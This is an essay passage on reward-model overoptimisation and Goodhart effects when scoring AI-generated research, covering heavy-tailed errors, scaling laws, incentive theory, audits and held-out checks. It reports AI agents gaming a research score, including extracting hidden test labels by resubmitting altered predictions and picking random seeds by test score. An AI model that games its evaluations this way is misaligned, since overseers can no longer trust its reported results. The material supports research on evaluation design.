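Suppose a work's score is its worth plus an error, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the average worth of works with a particular score:

worth = score × variance of worth / (variance of worth + variance of error).

Here the two variances are equal, so a work is worth half its score on average.

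| Works to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's worth | Worth if the score had no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the search widens, the gap between the winner's score and its worth grows, but its worth also keeps rising. An evaluator who knows how noisy the score is can correct for the gap by halving the score, and keep using it. The main drawback is that widening the search is inefficient, since going from 100 works to 10,000 adds slightly less than one standard deviation of worth.

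### Heavy-tailed errors

This result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. But an automated reviewer might judge nearly every paper sensibly and give an absurdly high score to one in ten thousand. Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if worth and error are independent, and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than worth, then as the required score rises, the average worth of the works that reach it falls back to the average of all works. If the error has a light enough tail and worth has no upper limit, the average worth of the selected works instead rises without limit.

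The effect can appear well before the extreme. The table below compares bell-curve errors with heavy-tailed errors whose probability density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². Both have a standard deviation of 1, and worth follows the same bell curve as before.

| Score | Average worth, bell-curve errors | Average worth, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
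| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a work that scores 20 is likely to be worth less than one that scores 2, because an error of 20 is far more likely than a worth of even 5. The highest-scoring of 100 works is worth about 1.2 on average, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 0.3. An evaluator who checked the score on ordinary papers would see nothing wrong, because the two kinds of error have the same standard deviation.

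Picking the highest-scoring work can still succeed if worth is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few works are worth far more than the rest. If worth is heavy-tailed and errors are normally distributed, the top scorer among 10,000 works typically scores about 15, and only about 0.3 of that is error. If both have the same heavy tail, the top score is about equally likely to come from high worth or from a large error.

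A few papers receive vastly more citations than the rest. If a few papers also add vastly more to knowledge, which is plausible for human papers, then a very high citation count is good evidence of a paper's worth, at least when the citations are independent. But a producer who can buy or generate citations can add 10,000 almost as easily as 10, so the error in the count no longer has a natural limit. At the bulk price of $5 each, 10,000 citations would cost $50,000, which is little for an AI company.

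Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. A review score out of 10 is already bounded, and an evaluator can cap citations by treating all counts above some level as equal, although the capped count no longer distinguishes a very good paper from a great one. Taking logarithms instead wouldn't help if a developer keeps only the top paper, because the papers stay in the same order.

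Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a system's outputs from those of the original model. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. For example, a system could behave as before 999 times out of 1,000 and otherwise produce something that is mistakenly scored 10,000. Its average score would rise by about 10, but the average worth of its outputs and most of its behaviour would stay the same.

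Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to score outputs. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and even a direct search for high-scoring text found only modest gains. Both models are small and old by current standards, and neither scored research. The proofs about selection also assume that the error in a work's score is independent of its worth, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice. If polishing a paper takes effort away from its experiments, the papers with the largest scoring errors may be worse than average.

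### Measuring over-optimisation

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores. They then trained smaller reward models, as proxies, on the large model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. When they selected answers or trained a model for high proxy scores, the true score rose at first and later fell.

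When they picked the best of n answers according to the proxy, the true score followed

true score = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best of 100 answers has a true score of 1.18. The true score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results of a search through 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has β log d in place of βd.

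Normally distributed errors that are independent of worth can't produce this decline, so the proxies must have had some other kind of error. Proxies that were larger or trained on more data did better. A penalty on KL divergence merely had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Later work found that removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same formula described how performance rose and fell in methods that train directly on human preferences. Longer answers often inflate scores, but correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

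Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more data helps. In their model, the best achievable gain in true score grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. Progress is slow, however. In the simplest version of the theory, 500 times as many comparisons raise the upper limit on the gain by less than 40%.

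The formula also suggests stopping the search once K exceeds log M, because the data then offer no further gain. For best-of-n selection, K is roughly log n, so a developer with 500 expert comparisons has little reason to choose among 10,000 drafts. The exact limit would depend on how well comparisons about one topic carry over to others. Aouad and colleagues also mention two partial remedies from earlier research: combining several reward models and scoring uncertain cases pessimistically.

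### Research steered by one score

In 2026, Anthropic tried steering AI research by a single number. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The weak teacher had about half a billion parameters and the strong student four billion. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

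(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

The agents shared findings and code, and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents had some advantage, since they had more working time and could invent methods, but the difference is very large.

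The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they no longer needed the teacher or the student. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept the one with the highest test score. If random variation has a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the best of 100 identical attempts will score about 0.125 too high.

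In the most inventive trick, an agent extracted hidden test labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting everything, and checking whether the score rose or fell. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

The methods transferred unevenly. Wen and colleagues took two ideas from the chat task and tried them on mathematics and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the method. The best idea worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where it gained 0.5 points, which could have been noise. They suspect they adapted the idea poorly.

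The agents made real progress, but the score of 0.97 overstates how useful their methods are elsewhere. A harder test set of the same kind would not have revealed this, because on mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder questions set aside for testing.

Even an exact score needs maintenance. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, where AI agents compete and collaborate on open mathematical problems. By May 2026 the agents had set 11 records. One problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in eleven dimensions, and the agents raised the best known number from 593 to 604. The organisers had to upgrade the checking program to 80-digit arithmetic because ordinary precision could not distinguish valid arrangements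 from ones with tiny overlaps. Once repaired, such a check measures exactly what the problem requires, but Bianchi and colleagues still worry that a public leaderboard may draw agents away from promising work that takes longer to produce results.

### Why rewards need different weights from estimates

Economists studied this diversion of effort long before AI agents existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure curiosity or creative thinking. A teacher who is strongly rewarded for test scores will spend less time encouraging these, so a fixed wage can be better, even when the tests measure basic skills accurately.

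In their model, an agent divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured task. If the agent doesn't mind risk and does some of both, the best reward per unit of measured performance is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. If B₁ = B₂ = 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the best reward for each unit of measured work is 0.5, although that unit is worth 1. If B₂ is 3 instead, the best reward is −0.5, so the employer should discourage the measured task.

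A second case involves effort that raises the measure and achieves nothing else. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, calls this manipulation. Suppose each unit of useful research brings one citation, and each unit of effort spent on attracting citations brings g. If e units of either effort cost e²/2, and the producer earns α per citation, then the producer does α units of useful research and gα units of manipulation. The value of the research minus the cost of all the effort is

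α − α²(1 + g²)/2,

which is highest when α = 1/(1 + g²).

| Citations per unit of manipulation (g) | Best reward per citation | Net value at the best reward | Net value at a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −4 |

The citation counts may still be excellent evidence. If producers differ only in how good they are at useful research, manipulation adds the same number of citations to everyone and the ranking stays correct. An evaluator estimating worth should then rely on the count fully, but one setting rewards should credit it at only a tenth of its face value when g is 3. The weights from the updating formula are therefore wrong for training a system. A measure's weight in training should depend on both how noisy it is and how easily the system can raise it without doing better research.

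Holmström uses Wells Fargo as his example of what happens otherwise. The American bank pressed its branches to sell more products to each customer and measured branch managers' performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

The theory also suggests remedies besides weaker rewards. An employer can forbid competing activities, or give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Similarly, a developer could use strong rewards to train one system to make programs faster, where tests are reliable, and train another with weaker rewards to choose research questions.

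### Measures kept out of training

A developer can train on one measure and hold back another for checking. If the training score rises but the held-out score doesn't, the developer should stop training. This kind of check, using the second automated reviewer, showed the limits of ScientistTwo's revisions. The drawback of holding back a measure is that training loses a useful signal.

Each use of a held-out measure also weakens it. A developer who compares 10,000 versions of a system on the measure and keeps the best is selecting partly for versions that benefit from its errors. The Anthropic agents also worked out individual labels from changes in the score. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Reporting only whether a result beats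 the previous best by a clear margin would leak less information but give honest researchers less to learn from.

The held-out measure should have different errors from the one used in training, so a second language model may be a poor choice. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles in the scientists' own papers. No AI judge's scores correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any criterion. The judges also favoured AI-generated hypotheses over the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI-generated hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the scientists' hypotheses. Replications or expert audits would therefore be better held-out measures for systems trained on automated reviews.

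### Random audits

An audit can deter gaming even if it covers only a small share of works. Suppose a producer gains 5 by gaming a measure and pays a penalty of 50 when caught. If the chance of being caught is p, gaming loses money on average when

50p > 5,

so audits must catch more than 10% of cases. If an audit recognises only 60% of gamed papers, the evaluator has to audit about 17% of all papers. For 1,000 papers at 20 hours per audit, that comes to more than 3,300 hours.

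A larger penalty would allow fewer audits, but audits are sometimes wrong. If they wrongly fail 5% of the honest papers they check, honest producers lose about 0.4 per paper on average. With a penalty of 500 and a tenth as many audits, the average loss is the same, but it falls on fewer producers, who each lose ten times as much. Researchers with unusual results would be most at risk, since these results are the hardest to check.

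Deterrence works less well on a system in training, because the system learns from the rewards it actually receives. If a training step compares eight gamed papers and each has a 12% chance of being caught, there is a 36% chance that none is caught, in which case the step rewards gaming. Over many steps the penalties should outweigh these rewards, but they teach the system to avoid only the kinds of gaming that audits detect. Some audits should therefore stay out of training.

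Audits are much more expensive as a way to keep the scores themselves accurate. You and colleagues calculate the correlation between score and worth when a venue checks a share q of papers:

correlation = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r),

where r is the variance of the proxy's errors divided by the variance of worth. With r = 1, a correlation of 0.9 requires checking about 52% of papers. But this formula blends a checked and an unchecked judgment into every score. If each paper is either fully checked or not checked at all, 1 − q replaces (1 − q)², and the required share rises to 77%. A venue that can audit only a tenth of its papers may deter cheating, but it should not expect the remaining scores to become much more reliable.

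### Delays, caps and replication

Funders can also pay later, when more evidence has arrived. Holmström argues that executives should wait longer before selling the shares they receive as pay, because immediate sales encourage short-term thinking. A funder could pay half of a research award at once and half after three years, if the result has held up. At a discount rate of 5%, $100 paid in three years is worth $86 today, and small groups may not be able to wait. Delayed payment also works only on people and companies, because training a model requires faster feedback. If the later payment depends on citations, the producer has three years to collect them dishonestly.

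A cap on submissions reduces the load on reviewers and gives the producer fewer chances to benefit from a lucky error. But a producer with a copy of the automated reviewer can score 10,000 drafts privately and submit one, so caps are more useful when the producer can't compute the score. They also need to apply to the person or company responsible, because an agent could otherwise return under a new name. Whether a cap raises or lowers the winner's worth depends on how the errors are distributed. With bell-curve errors, a cap of 10 works instead of 10,000 lowers it from 2.7 to 1.1. With the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier example, a cap of 100 would raise it from 0.3 to 1.2.

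Independent replication adds a second measurement whose errors are independent of the first's. In the bell-curve example, if each of the 10,000 works gets two independent scores and the highest average wins, the winner's worth rises from 2.7 to 3.1. Rescoring only the top 100 achieves nearly all of this gain with 1% of the extra scoring. Even that is a lot of work in many fields, because each replication may take months.

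A replication also has to avoid repeating the original study's errors. Another laboratory that runs the same code on the same data will reproduce any bug in the code. Anthropic's transfer tests were more demanding because they applied each method to a new problem, where a trick specific to the original data would probably fail. Even a perfect replication shows only that a result is correct and does not establish its importance.

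### When to retire a measure

An evaluator should decide in advance when to stop using a measure, because people who have benefited from it will defend it. For example, the evaluator could audit 100 random works each year and retire the measure if its correlation with the auditors' ratings of worth is below 0.35 two years in a row.

Two years of low results are required because one could be due to chance. If the true correlation is 0.5, a sample of 100 works falls below 0.35 about 4% of the time, and two samples in a row do so about 0.1% of the time. If the true correlation has dropped to 0.2, both samples fall below 0.35 about nine times in ten. Waiting for the second sample adds a year's delay, which is a long time when developers release new models every few months. An evaluator with enough auditors could check quarterly.

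The rule can miss a failure among the highest scores, since a random sample of 100 works contains only about one from the top 1%. As with automated reviewers, the evaluator should audit extra works from the top 1%, then compare their average worth with that of the next 9%. If the top 1% are no better, the measure is no longer a good way to select the best works, even if it can still identify weak ones.

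A correlation also describes past behaviour. A fall in the share of claims that evaluators can check may give an earlier warning.

Retiring a measure makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare, and producers will start optimising for the replacement. But the retired measure may become informative again once nobody gains from raising it. An evaluator could keep collecting it privately and later use it as a held-out check, provided that new systems aren't trained on it.

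### Training research habits instead of scoring papers

These protections are all meant for research systems that are trained to produce high-scoring papers. Developers could instead train systems in good research habits, such as checking their own work, considering other explanations, making predictions before an experiment and questioning assumptions. They would then not need a formula that gives the best possible paper the highest score. They would teach these habits on problems with checkable answers and hope that the habits carry over to problems whose answers can't be checked.

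Human training is some evidence that this can work. A doctoral student can become a competent researcher after writing only a few papers, long before anyone knows their impact. Developers already make useful conversational assistants by combining several kinds of training, without a formula for a perfect conversation. But many doctoral students don't become good researchers, and the ones who do bring years of other experience and often real curiosity.

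To reward the habits, a developer still has to measure them, and any such measure is also a proxy. Bao and colleagues found that all 26 language models they tested proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an effect is absent, much less often than human authors did. Rewarding a system for each null hypothesis would probably close this gap but produce many pointless hypotheses. A reward for checking could similarly produce long lists of checks that never find anything.

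Some research habits are easier to score reliably. A developer can plant an error in a program and check whether the system finds it. The developer can also score predictions by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a system estimates that an experiment has a 70% chance of success, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90%, so it does best by reporting its actual estimate. It could still lower its penalty by choosing experiments with obvious results, so the developer would have to choose the experiments or reward informative ones separately.

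The Anthropic study suggests that good research habits are not enough while agents are still strongly rewarded for the score. Wen and colleagues found that agents did better without a fixed workflow, partly because they ran small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment. Agents of the same kind also extracted test labels, and skill at designing informative experiments helps with that as well as with legitimate research.

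Training on habits could work well with weak rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage succeeds only if the agent will do some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. For an AI system, that willingness would have to come from earlier training. A developer could train mainly on habits, give paper scores little or no weight, and use the scores afterwards to check whether the habits led to better research. To test this approach, the developer could train two copies of one model with the same computing budget, one for habits and one for paper scores. Experts would then audit random samples of their work without knowing which copy produced it. The test should use fields that neither copy trained on, because training for habits is only worth the extra effort if they carry over to new fields.
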